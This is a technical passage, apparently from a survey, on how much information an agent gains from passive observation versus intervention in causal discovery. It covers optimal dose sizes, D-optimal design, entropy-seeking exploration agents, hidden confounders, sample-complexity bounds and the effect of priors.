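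Now suppose the agent only watches. Doses vary naturally around the usual level with variance 1, for reasons unrelated to how patients respond, so a given dose has the same effect whether the agent sets it or not. The average gain from one observation is the average of ½ log₂(1 + x²) over the doses that occur. A logarithm grows ever more slowly, so the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average of x² is 1, so the average gain is at most ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. It is exactly 0.5 bits if the natural doses are always +1 or −1, and about 0.38 bits if they follow a normal distribution.

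By the same argument, n passive observations yield at most ½ log₂(1 + n) bits. The agent would need at least 100 of them to match one intervention at a dose of 10, and at least 10,000 to match one at a dose of 100. It can't realistically wait for a dose of 10 to occur naturally, because under a normal distribution with variance 1, a value at least that far from the mean has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

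Intervening reveals θ faster than passive observation does because the agent can choose doses that rarely or never occur naturally. This advantage differs from the one that Markov equivalence creates, since the agent already knows that the drug affects the response and passive observation will eventually reveal θ to any precision. If the natural doses varied more widely, the agent would learn more from passive observation.

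The formula sets no upper limit on the useful dose, so an agent that follows it will choose the highest dose available. In practice, someone has to set the limit. *Interventions, Where and How?* searches for the best value of each variable within fixed bounds, which could represent a range of permitted doses. Its causal models are nonlinear, so the gain can rise and fall several times within those bounds. The method therefore tests a few values and uses the results to decide which to try next.

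### One large intervention can reveal causal direction

Size can also help an agent that does not know which way an arrow points. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Jointly interventional and observational data*, consider two variables with X₁ → X₂. X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ₁², and X₂ equals βX₁ plus noise of variance σ₂². If an experimenter sets X₁ to u, the two directions make different forecasts for X₂:

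- If X₁ causes X₂, then X₂ is normal with mean βu and variance σ₂².
- If X₂ causes X₁, then X₂ keeps its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance β²σ₁² + σ₂².

As u grows, the two means move apart while the variances stay the same, so the forecasts overlap less. For a large enough u, one run will almost certainly show which forecast is right. At u = 0, the forecasts differ only in their variance, so the experimenter needs many runs to tell them apart.

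To put this in bits, let β, σ₁ and σ₂ all equal 1, and give each direction a probability of one half. Passive observation again yields 0 bits about the direction. Numerical integration gives these gains for a single intervention:

| Value u given to X₁, in standard deviations | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 10 | more than 0.99 |

Here the gain levels off at 1 bit because the agent began with 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the two forecasts barely overlap, a larger u makes the outcome more extreme but adds almost no information. In the dose example, the gain could grow without limit because θ was continuous, so the agent could always learn it more precisely.

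Hauser and Bühlmann tested the effect of intervention size on 4,000 random linear models with 10 to 40 variables. Each simulated data set had as many interventional runs as the model had variables, and the rest were passive. The average intervention ranged from 1 to 50 standard deviations. In data sets of 1,000 runs, increasing intervention size alone substantially improved the estimated graphs, although the improvement was not clear for models with 10 variables. They expect, but do not prove, that a few large enough interventions can identify the interventional equivalence class when there is plenty of passive data.

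### D-optimal design and extreme inputs

Statisticians arrived at a similar preference for extreme inputs through regression, in which they fit a line or a surface to measurements. Suppose that the agent in the dose example does not know the baseline response either, so that

y = θ₀ + θ₁x + noise

After n runs, a two-by-two matrix M summarizes the information in the chosen doses. Its top row is n and Σx, and its bottom row is Σx and Σx². If both unknowns have independent normal priors with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the total gain is ½ log₂ det(I + M), where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. With a vague prior, I has little effect, so the agent maximizes its gain by choosing doses that maximize det(M), a rule called D-optimal design.

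For two runs, the determinant works out to

det(M) = 2(x₁² + x₂²) − (x₁ + x₂)² = (x₁ − x₂)²

so the best pair of doses is the lowest and the highest that the agent can give. When there are several inputs, such as a dose and a temperature, the same reasoning leads to the corners of the permitted region. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on choosing where to take measurements, explains that spreading the inputs out reduces the standard errors of the estimated coefficients.

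The corners are optimal "for better or worse", according to the chapter. A straight line fitted to measurements at only two doses will pass close to them even if the true relation is curved, so the agent cannot detect the curve. If the relation is curved, the agent will overestimate how much it has learned.

The same issue arises when the agent chooses one measurement at a time. Its forecasts from a fitted line become less precise further from the average of the doses it has already tried. With constant noise, the greatest gain therefore comes from measuring at an edge of the permitted range. This is reasonable if the agent wants to know the coefficients and the response really is linear. But it can be wasteful when the agent cares only about ordinary doses, because under some response models measuring an extreme dose provides almost no information about them.

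An agent can address part of this problem by specifying what it wants to know. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) derives a different rule for selecting data for each of three things a learner might want information about. All three rules assume that the hypothesis class is correct, which he suggests may be their main weakness.

### When the most uncertain outcome is the most informative

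In the dose example, an agent could skip the subtraction and choose the dose with the least predictable response. The noise is the same at every dose, so subtracting it lowers every score equally without changing the ranking. Whenever the average noise is the same for every action, maximizing expected information gain and maximizing outcome entropy lead to the same choice.

Choosing measurements by the entropy of their outcomes is called maximum entropy sampling. A typical use is deciding which of several sites should get a sensor. If the agent wants to know the readings at all the sites, its total uncertainty is

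H(all sites) = H(measured sites) + H(other sites | measured sites)

The total entropy does not depend on where the sensors go, so the agent leaves the least uncertainty about the other sites by measuring the set with the highest joint entropy. Suppose each site is equally likely to read high or low, sites A and B always give the same reading, and site C is unrelated to them. The total is then 2 bits. Measuring A and B yields 1 bit and leaves C unknown, while measuring A and C yields both bits. No noise has to be subtracted here, because each hypothesis is a complete list of readings and so predicts every measurement exactly.

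The shortcut fails if some actions are noisier than others. Suppose the agent can measure the response to a dose of 10 with a good instrument, whose noise has variance 1, or a crude one, whose noise has variance 1,000. The predicted reading has variance 101 with the good instrument and 1,100 with the crude one. An agent that maximized outcome entropy would choose the crude instrument and gain 0.07 bits instead of the 3.3 bits it would have gained from the good one.

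Maximizing outcome entropy can even lead an agent to watch when it should intervene. Take the earlier pair of variables that are each 0 or 1 and agree with probability 0.9. Watching both has an outcome entropy of 1.469 bits, since the agent cannot predict X and can only partly predict Y from it. Setting X to 1 and watching Y has an outcome entropy of only 0.881 bits. An agent that scored actions by outcome entropy would therefore always watch, and it would never learn which variable is the cause, because all of the uncertainty in watching is noise. The intervention would give it the 0.147 bits of information calculated earlier.

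### Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents

This distinction separates two generations of knowledge-seeking agents. The agents that Orseau proposed in 2011 seek outcomes that are improbable under their own predictive distribution. The Shannon agent receives a score of −log₂ p(o | a) for outcome o, so its expected score for an action is the outcome entropy, H(O | a). The Square agent receives −p(o | a), which also favors unlikely outcomes but stays bounded as they become rarer.

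*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces this objective with expected information gain. It shows that the resulting agent, called KL-KSA after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not treat noise as information and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

The Shannon agent and the information-seeking agent behave identically when every hypothesis is deterministic. Each hypothesis then gives one outcome a probability of 1 and all others 0, so H(O | θ, a) is zero and the gain equals the outcome entropy. Any uncertainty in the forecast comes from the agent not knowing which hypothesis is true, as in the earlier example of a prize in one of two boxes.

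Even in this setting, the Square and Shannon agents can rank actions differently. Suppose one action has two equally likely outcomes, and another has four outcomes with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The Square agent prefers the first action, which has an expected score of −0.50, compared with −0.52 for the second. The Shannon agent prefers the second, which scores 1.36 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first.

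*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a subtler case in which entropy is misleading. Its hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next outcome can add up to less than 1. In the paper's example, action α has a 10% chance of producing output, which would be a 0 under one hypothesis and a 1 under the other. Action β has a 50% chance of producing output, which would be a 0 under both. Only α can distinguish the hypotheses, but an agent that applies the entropy formula to these incomplete probabilities scores α at 0.43 and β at 0.5, so it chooses β. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 corrects this by giving α a score of 1 bit and β a score of 0.

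Rescaling does not help when the environment is random. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might otherwise watch a detuned television forever. He also argued that an agent cannot fake knowledge the way it can fake a reward, because it already knows whatever it might plant in its surroundings. That argument does not apply to a random signal, because the agent does not know what will appear on the screen next. The entropy-seeking version therefore keeps scoring highly without learning anything.

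### The noisy tile

Aslanides demonstrated this failure in AIXIjs, a program that runs knowledge-seeking agents in a web browser. The agents explore a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step an agent can move or stay where it is, and it detects which neighboring tiles are walls. One tile is a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is on it. Aslanides placed a tile that emits random signals next to the starting position. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze as usual.

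The Shannon agent, which seeks entropy, scores watching the noise far above exploring the maze. Suppose it knows the maze's layout and the payout rate, and considers all 100 tiles equally likely to hold the dispenser. It then has log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to learn. Stepping onto its first tile has an expected gain of only about 0.06 bits, because the dispenser is probably somewhere else. If the noisy tile emits one of 16 equally likely signals, watching it has an outcome entropy of 4 bits at every step. Two steps of noise therefore score 8 bits, which is more than the agent could learn from the whole maze.

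The dispenser is also a source of noise, so the agents behave differently even without a special tile. Aslanides compared them in an ordinary maze under two models. In the location model, the agent knows everything except where the dispenser is. In the tile-by-tile model, it holds separate beliefs about each tile and is unsure about the walls and the payout rates. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles each agent visited in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

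| Agent | Location model | Tile-by-tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

Under the location model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. But the dispenser's payouts still have an entropy of 0.81 bits per step, so the Shannon and Square agents stay there. The information-seeking agent expects to gain nothing from any action, so it moves at random. This accounts for part of its lead in this column, which makes the share of tiles visited a poor measure of what the agents know. The tile-by-tile model allows a better comparison because an agent can still learn from unvisited tiles after it has found the dispenser.

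The comparison also depends on how the agents plan. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter use a planning method that needs an upper limit on an agent's score. The Shannon agent's score has no upper limit, so they had to choose one arbitrarily. This choice may have contributed to the gap between the Shannon and Square agents, which both seek entropy. It does not affect the noisy-tile result in the same way, since both agents got stuck there.

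An information-seeking agent will watch a random process for a while if it does not know the odds. Suppose it considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The first toss has an outcome entropy of 1 bit and an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After ten tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the next toss still has an outcome entropy of 1 bit, but its expected gain has fallen to 0.06 bits. After a hundred evenly split tosses, the expected gain is 0.007 bits. Aslanides and colleagues observed this kind of learning in the tile-by-tile model, where the information-seeking agent continued to refine its estimates for tiles it had already visited. With enough data, the agent loses interest in any one source of noise, while an entropy-seeking agent does not.

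### Large effects that teach little

The size of an intervention is an even rougher guide to its value than the entropy of its outcome. In the dose example, a large dose was informative because it magnified the agent's uncertainty about θ, but that uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns. If the agent gives a dose of 100 twice, the first run yields 6.6 bits and the second yields 0.5, the same as a first dose of 1 would have yielded.

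If the agent already knows θ to within a standard deviation of 0.001, a dose of 100 yields about 0.007 bits. With θ close to 2, the patient's response will be about 200 times the size of the usual noise, but the agent can predict it almost as accurately as someone who knows θ exactly.

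## When does passive observation teach as much as intervening, or more?

An intervention can remove information, because once the agent sets a variable, its value no longer reflects its usual causes. Suppose X causes Y, and X is either 0 or 1. The agent knows exactly how Y responds to X but doesn't know q, the frequency with which X=1 naturally, and considers every value of q equally likely.

Watching X once is like the first toss of the coin of unknown bias described earlier, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing q would leave −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of noise, which averages 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits, over the uniform prior. Therefore

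EIG(watch) = 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits

If the agent sets X to 1 instead, it will see X=1 whatever q is, and it already knows how Y will respond. The outcome doesn't depend on q, so do(X=x) yields 0 bits, however often the agent repeats it.

### Known graph, unknown mechanisms

The same loss occurs in any graph the agent already knows. If the agent's beliefs about the mechanisms are independent of each other, the expected information gain from watching is a sum with one term per variable. Each term is the information the agent expects to gain about that variable's mechanism from seeing the variable and its parents. Setting X removes the term for X. It also changes the values that reach X's descendants, which can make their terms larger or smaller. Intervening teaches more than watching only if the other terms grow, in total, by more than the lost term for X.

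*Probabilistic Active Learning of Functions in Structural Causal Models*, by Rubenstein, Tolstikhin and colleagues, illustrates the choice with a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃. For a numerical example, suppose every variable is 0 or 1. The agent has a uniform prior for each of three unknown frequencies: how often X₁ is 1, how often X₂ copies X₁, and how often X₃ copies X₂. The table gives the expected gain in bits from one run.

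| Action | Frequency of X₁ | Link from X₁ to X₂ | Link from X₂ to X₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.836 |
| Set X₁ | 0 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.557 |
| Set X₂ | 0.279 | 0 | 0.279 | 0.557 |
| Set X₃ | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0 | 0.557 |

Watching teaches the agent more because a reading is equally informative about a link whatever value the parent takes. In Rubenstein and colleagues' version, each link is an unknown curve, and a reading is informative mainly about the part of the curve near the parent's value. Watching then teaches the agent about both curves, but only where X₁ and X₂ usually fall. Setting X₁ lets the agent choose where to learn about the first curve and also teaches it something about the second. Setting X₂ lets the agent choose where to learn about the second curve but teaches it nothing about the first.

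Being able to set X matters most when the informative value of X is rare. Suppose X=1 happens 1% of the time, and the agent knows this but does not know how likely Y is when X=1. With a uniform prior over that probability, an observation has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.279, or about 0.003 bits, while do(X=1) has an expected gain of 0.279 bits.

The best action can also change as the agent learns. Suppose the agent starts out ignorant of X's frequency as well, and so gives X=1 a probability of one half. Watching once then has an expected gain of 0.279 bits about the frequency plus half of 0.279 bits about the effect, or 0.418 bits in total. The expected gain from do(X=1) is 0.279 bits, so the agent should watch first. If its first two observations both show X=0, the expected gain from a third falls to about 0.22 bits, which is less than the gain from do(X=1), so it should intervene next.

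### Facts about the present, and effects nobody has tested

Sometimes the agent wants to know a fact about the present situation rather than a mechanism. With the barometer probabilities given earlier, the agent starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a storm will follow. Reading the needle reduces this to an average of 0.66 bits, a gain of 0.15, while holding the needle down gives no information about the storm.

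Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) show in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that setting X can increase uncertainty about Y, even though learning the value of X never does so on average. For example, if someone could force the air pressure low every day, the chance of a storm would rise from 25% to 60%, and the entropy of whether a storm occurs would rise from 0.81 to 0.97 bits. The rule that expected information gain is never negative still holds, because it applies to a hypothesis that the action leaves unchanged, whereas forcing the pressure low changes the weather that the agent is trying to predict.

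Observation can reveal the effects of interventions that nobody has performed. If the agent knows the barometer's graph, it can read the effect of do(pressure = low) on storms from the records, because pressure and storms have no common cause in the graph. Tian and Pearl worked out exactly which graphs allow this for interventions on a single variable. For many of those graphs, *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations* (Bhattacharyya, Kandasamy and Maran, 2020) gives an algorithm that estimates the outcome of the intervention from passive data alone.

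The number of observations it needs grows roughly as n/ε², where n is the number of variables and ε is the permitted error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The guarantee assumes that no variable has too many parents, that hidden causes do not link too many variables together, and that certain combinations of values are not too rare.

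### Hidden common causes

Neither observational nor interventional data is always enough on its own when an unrecorded variable affects both X and Y. Suppose X is whether a person takes a vitamin supplement and Y is whether they stay healthy over the winter. People who exercise may be more likely both to take the supplement and to stay healthy, but exercise is not in the records.

If half of all people take the supplement, these four hypotheses are all possible. The table gives the probability of staying healthy.

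| Hypothesis | Chose to take it | Chose not to | Made to take it | Made not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect, no hidden cause | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Small effect, no hidden cause | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Small effect, hidden cause adds to it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Large effect, hidden cause works against it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two columns about people's own choices give P(y | x), and the other two give P(y | do(x)). An agent that considers the four hypotheses equally likely has 2 bits to learn. From unlimited observation, it would learn whether the natural gap is 0.4 or 0.2, and from unlimited intervention, it would learn the supplement's true effect. Either alone would provide 1 bit and leave the probability of a hidden cause unchanged. With both kinds of data, the agent can compare the two gaps and learn both bits.

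In general, if P(y | x) differs from P(y | do(x)), X's effect on Y does not explain the whole association. If Y does not cause X and the records are a representative sample, the rest must come from a hidden common cause. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that there is no hidden common cause, because the effects of several could cancel out.

The example also shows a weakness in choosing one action at a time. If the agent cares only about whether a hidden cause exists, its next observation and its next intervention each have an expected gain of 0 bits, although large enough samples of both would answer the question.

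### Mixing the two kinds of data

Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, calculate how the mix of the two kinds of data affects the speed of learning. They consider two variables, X and Y, and three hypotheses with equal prior probability: X causes Y, Y causes X, or there is no link. They assume no hidden causes, linear links, and normal noise with unknown variances. Without intervention, both variables average zero. Of the agent's N samples, a share η are passive observations. In the rest, an experimenter sets X to the same value x.

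If either causal link is real, the probability the agent assigns to the wrong hypotheses eventually shrinks roughly as e^(−ND), where the rate D depends on η. If D is 0.5, ten more samples shrink that probability by a factor of about 150. With observations alone, D is zero, and the agent's final belief about direction depends on its prior.

When X causes Y, the experimenter is setting the cause, and the rate is

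D(η) = ½ ln( ηV + (1 − η)V′ ) − (η/2) ln V − ((1 − η)/2) ln σ²

Here w is the strength of the link, v is X's natural variance, and σ² is the variance of the noise in Y. Y's natural variance is V = w²v + σ², and V′ = w²x² + σ² is the average of Y² while the experimenter holds X at x.

When Y causes X, the experimenter is setting the effect, and the rate is

D(η) = (η/2) ln(s²/τ²) + ½ ln( 1 − η²w²u / (ηs² + (1 − η)x²) )

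where u is Y's variance, τ² is the variance of the noise in X, and s² = w²u + τ² is X's natural variance.

To compare the two, suppose the cause accounts for 80% of the effect's natural variance and the experimenter sets X to either 0.2 or 2 times its natural standard deviation. The formulas then give these rates, with the top and bottom rows as limits.

| Share of observations, η | Setting the cause, x = 0.2 | Setting the cause, x = 2 | Setting the effect, x = 0.2 | Setting the effect, x = 2 |
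|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the experimenter sets the effect, the rate of learning is zero with only observations or only interventions, because of the ambiguity that Hauser and Bühlmann identified for an experimenter who only sets X. Learning is therefore always fastest with a mixture of the two.

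When the intervention on the cause is large, observations only slow the agent's learning, because each one takes the place of a more informative intervention. But with a smaller intervention (x = 0.2), the agent learns more than twice as fast from a mixture with 30% observations as from interventions alone.

This is because a mild intervention reveals the cause mainly by reducing the variation in Y. In the example, if the noise in Y has variance 1, Y's natural variance is 5, of which 4 comes from X. Holding X still removes that 4, but if Y were the cause, its variance would stay at 5. Holding X at 0.2 also shifts Y's average by 0.4, which is small compared with the noise. The agent can recognize the drop in variance only if it knows the usual variance, which it learns by observing.

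Lungu and colleagues derive the exact condition under which adding observations helps. Let S = w²v/σ² be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and let r = x²/v be the squared size of the intervention relative to X's natural variance. When X is the cause, some observations improve the rate if

S(1 − r) / (1 + rS) > ln(1 + S)

If the noise is very large, X contributes so little to Y's variance that the agent can hardly detect when that contribution is removed. If the noise is very small, even a mild intervention shifts Y's average noticeably, so the agent doesn't need the comparison. Observations therefore help only when the noise is moderate. Solving the inequality for r shows that the intervention must also be quite mild, with x within about 0.48 natural standard deviations of zero.

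This condition compares mixtures with the same total number of samples. If only the number of interventions is fixed, adding observations always increases the rate. With unlimited observations, the rate per intervention on the cause would rise from 0.07 to about 0.42 for x = 0.2, and from 1.42 to about 2.0 for x = 2.

The theory was checked in simulations whose priors treat the two causal directions equally. When the experimenter sets the cause, the predicted rates were 0.53 with 10% observations, 0.30 with 50%, and 0.07 with 90%. At those rates, shrinking the probability of error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 13, 23 and 99 samples. Roughly 12, 12 and 10 of these are interventions, so in this setting nearly 90 extra observations replace only about two interventions. The simulated beliefs followed the predicted rate closely when most samples were interventions and less closely as the share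 of observations rose.

If X and Y have no link, the agent's remaining doubt shrinks only as 1/√N, not exponentially, whether the data come from observation or intervention. Reducing that doubt by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes a million times as much data. The agent can rule out a strong link quickly, but a very weak link produces almost the same data as no link.

The agent is assumed to know in advance that Y averages zero when nobody intervenes, so it can recognize a shift without any passive observations. This makes interventions look more self-sufficient than they often are. If the agent had to learn this average, holding X at a single value would not be enough to show that Y had moved. It would also need passive observations or interventions that hold X at a different value.

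### How many interventions can observation replace?

In *Sample Complexity of Distinguishing Cause from Effect*, Acharya, Bhadane and colleagues (2023) ask how many interventional samples an agent needs if it already has a given number of observations. Two correlated variables, X and Y, can each take k values. Either X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden variable causes both. The agent must find the right answer with probability at least 2/3, even in the worst case.

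To test whether X causes Y, the agent compares the distribution of Y under do(X=x) with P(y | x) and P(y), both of which it can estimate from observation. The result matches P(y | x) if X causes Y, and P(y) otherwise. Because X and Y are correlated, these two distributions differ for at least some x. More observations improve both estimates and help the agent find a value of x for which they differ clearly.

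Let ε be the minimum strength of the correlation, measured as the total variation distance between the joint distribution and what it would be if X and Y were independent. The table shows the bounds and an example with k = 10,000 and ε = 0.2. The example figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors, so they show only the rough scale.

| Observations | Interventional samples needed | Example: observations | Example: interventional samples |
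|---|---|---|---|
| None | k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) | 0 | 4,000 |
| About k | √k/ε² | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| About k²/ε² | 1/ε² | 2.5 billion | 25 |

The first 10,000 observations replace about 1,500 interventional samples, or one for every seven observations. After that, replacing each further interventional sample takes about a million observations. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether an agent with between k and k²/ε² observations could need fewer than √k/ε² interventional samples. They prove that the agent always needs at least about 1/ε² interventional samples, however many observations it has.

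The agent needs no observations here only because the problem assumes that X and Y are correlated. It sets X to various values and checks whether the distribution of Y changes, then does the same with the roles reversed. If neither variable responds to the other, it concludes that a hidden cause is responsible for the correlation. Without the assumption, the agent could not tell a hidden cause from no link, and it would have to observe X and Y to find out.

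Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions*, extend the approach to continuous variables with d dimensions each. No finite number of samples is enough for arbitrary continuous distributions, so they assume that the probability densities are smooth and never fall too close to zero. They measure the correlation by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and again call its minimum ε. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε^t samples of each kind, where

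t = max( 2, 1 + d/(2β) )

and β measures how smooth the densities are. For two-dimensional variables with β = 2, t is 2, so halving ε requires about four times as many samples. For ten-dimensional variables with β = 1, t is 6, and halving ε requires about 64 times as many.

Jamshidi and colleagues also give an interventions-only version whose bound on interventional samples is of the same order. Observations could still be useful for continuous variables, because the bounds give a sufficient number of samples, not a necessary number, and omit constants that observations might reduce. As in the discrete case, the interventions-only method takes the correlation as given.

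Both papers treat a hidden cause as an alternative to a direct effect. In the supplement example, two of the hypotheses combine a hidden cause with a real effect, a mixture these tests do not cover. Under those hypotheses, P(y | do(x)) matches neither P(y | x) nor P(y), so the agent has to estimate the size of the effect, not just choose between two predictions.

### Gain per unit cost

Observation often costs much less than intervention. A hospital may already hold thousands of patient records, while a trial of a new dose needs staff, money and volunteers. Rubenstein and colleagues divide the expected benefit of each action by its cost and choose the action with the highest ratio, with watching as one of the options. They measure benefit as the expected reduction in squared error, weighted by how much the user cares about each input. The same rule works with bits:

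value of a = EIG(a) / cost(a)

In the earlier dose example, a passive observation yields about 0.38 bits and an intervention at a dose of 10 yields about 3.33. If an observation takes 1 unit of resources and the intervention takes 5, they yield 0.38 and 0.67 bits per unit, so the agent should intervene. If the intervention takes 20 units, it yields only 0.17 bits per unit, so the agent should observe.

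The ratios change as the agent learns. With the intervention at 20 units and typical natural doses, the agent makes five observations before it switches to intervening. By then, another observation would yield about 0.100 bits per unit and the intervention about 0.104.

Comparing ratios one step at a time can waste a limited budget. Suppose the agent has exactly 20 units. Following the rule, it starts with an observation, which leaves too little for the intervention, so it spends the rest on observations too. The twenty observations yield at most ½ log₂ 21, or about 2.2 bits, whereas the single intervention would have yielded 3.33 bits. Under a fixed budget, the agent should compare whole sets of actions that fit within it.

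The 2021 paper *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* suggests another comparison, which values an intervention by the number of samples that would give the same confidence without it. In the dose example, an intervention at a dose of 10 is worth at least 100 observations, so it is the cheaper way to gain that much information if it costs less than 100 times as much as one observation.

No such exchange rate exists when observation cannot reveal what the agent wants to learn. In the earlier two-variable example, the agent knows all the natural probabilities and wants only the direction of the arrow. Observing yields 0 bits, so its ratio of information to cost is zero at any price above zero. One intervention yields 0.147 bits, so its ratio is higher even if it costs a million times as much as an observation.

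## How much does the preference depend on the prior?

Expected information gain is an average over the agent's own beliefs, so two agents considering the same hypotheses and choosing from the same actions can rank those actions differently. The ranking depends on the prior probabilities the agent gives to causal graphs and to the possible mechanisms within each graph.

### Confidence lowers the value of a test

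In the earlier two-variable example, do(X=1) had an expected gain of 0.147 bits for an agent that gave "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equal probability. Here is the expected gain from the same intervention for agents with other priors.

| Belief that X causes Y | Uncertainty (bits) | Gain from do(X=1) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.147 |
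| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.062 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the agent's belief that X causes Y from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the gain by a factor of about 20. When the agent is nearly certain, the gain is roughly 0.74 times its remaining doubt, so each further tenfold drop in doubt also cuts the gain about tenfold.

The low score reflects what the agent expects to learn, which may differ greatly from what it would actually learn. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that X causes Y, but in fact Y causes X. Each run of do(X=1) would shift the odds toward the truth by 0.74 bits on average, so about nine runs would bring the agent to even odds. An agent that initially gave the truth a one-in-a-million chance would need about 27 runs. But that agent expects less than a millionth of a bit from the first run, so it will probably never start if the experiment takes any noticeable effort or expense.

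If the agent gives "Y causes X" a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a ratio and the result is still zero. The hypothesis also drops out of the predictive distribution, so it adds nothing to the expected information gain of any experiment.

### When the prior favors watching

A change in the prior can also reverse the ranking of watching and intervening. This can happen when the hypotheses again include one in which X and Y have no link and agree half the time. As before, watching tests for a link and setting X tests whether X causes Y. In both tests, the agent compares a forecast of 90% agreement with one of 50%. The gain from watching therefore depends only on the total probability of the two linked hypotheses, and the gain from setting X depends only on the probability that X causes Y.

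| X causes Y | Y causes X | No link | Gain from watching | Gain from setting X | Gain from setting Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0 |

An agent that considers all three hypotheses equally likely should observe first, although the expected gain is only slightly higher than for intervening. If X and Y agree in that first observation, the probability of a link rises to 0.78. The expected gain from observing again is then 0.111 bits, compared with 0.136 bits for setting X, so the agent should switch to intervening.

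The bottom row could describe an agent that knows X always happens before Y and so rules out "Y causes X". If there are no hidden causes, the agent then learns exactly as much from watching as from setting X.

The same dependence appears with more variables. If an agent considers all 25 graphs on three variables equally likely, observation cannot resolve 1.43 bits of its uncertainty. If the agent instead considers the 11 equivalence classes equally likely, and the graphs within each class equally likely, observation cannot resolve only 0.94 bits. The first figure is higher because equal belief in every graph gives more weight to large classes, where observation leaves the most uncertainty for interventions to resolve.

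### Score-equivalent priors

So far the agent has known the mechanisms of each graph. If it has to estimate them, it needs a prior over them, and it scores a graph by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the mechanisms the graph could have. A score-equivalent prior gives Markov equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood for any observational data, so the agent learns nothing from observation about the direction of edges that differ within a class.

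Murphy chose a prior called BDeu because it has this property. For a variable with r possible values, whose parents have q possible combinations of values, the prior adds 1/(rq) of an imaginary observation to each count. With two binary variables, this amounts to a quarter of an observation in each of the four cells of the joint table, whichever way the arrow points.

A uniform prior over every unknown frequency is not score-equivalent, though it may seem just as neutral. It adds one imaginary observation to each count, for a total of two for the cause and four for the effect, so the two graphs start from different imaginary data. The table shows the probability of each possible result of two passive observations under each graph.

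| Result of two observations | Uniform prior, X causes Y | Uniform prior, Y causes X | BDeu prior, either graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both repeat | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.625 |
| Only X repeats | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Only Y repeats | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| Neither repeats | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

Under the uniform prior, an agent that sees X keep the same value while Y changes should raise its belief in "X causes Y" from 0.5 to 0.57. The expected information gain about causal direction from watching twice is about 0.006 bits, compared with exactly zero under BDeu. Intervening twice, with X set to 0 in one run and 1 in the other, would yield 0.021 bits under the uniform prior, so intervening is still more informative in this case.

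Herlau also uses a score-equivalent prior. He places a single prior on the joint table of X and Y, with no reference to causal direction, and derives each graph's mechanisms from it. But he says in a footnote that the assumption behind it is "not innocent", because other researchers infer causal direction from observational data.

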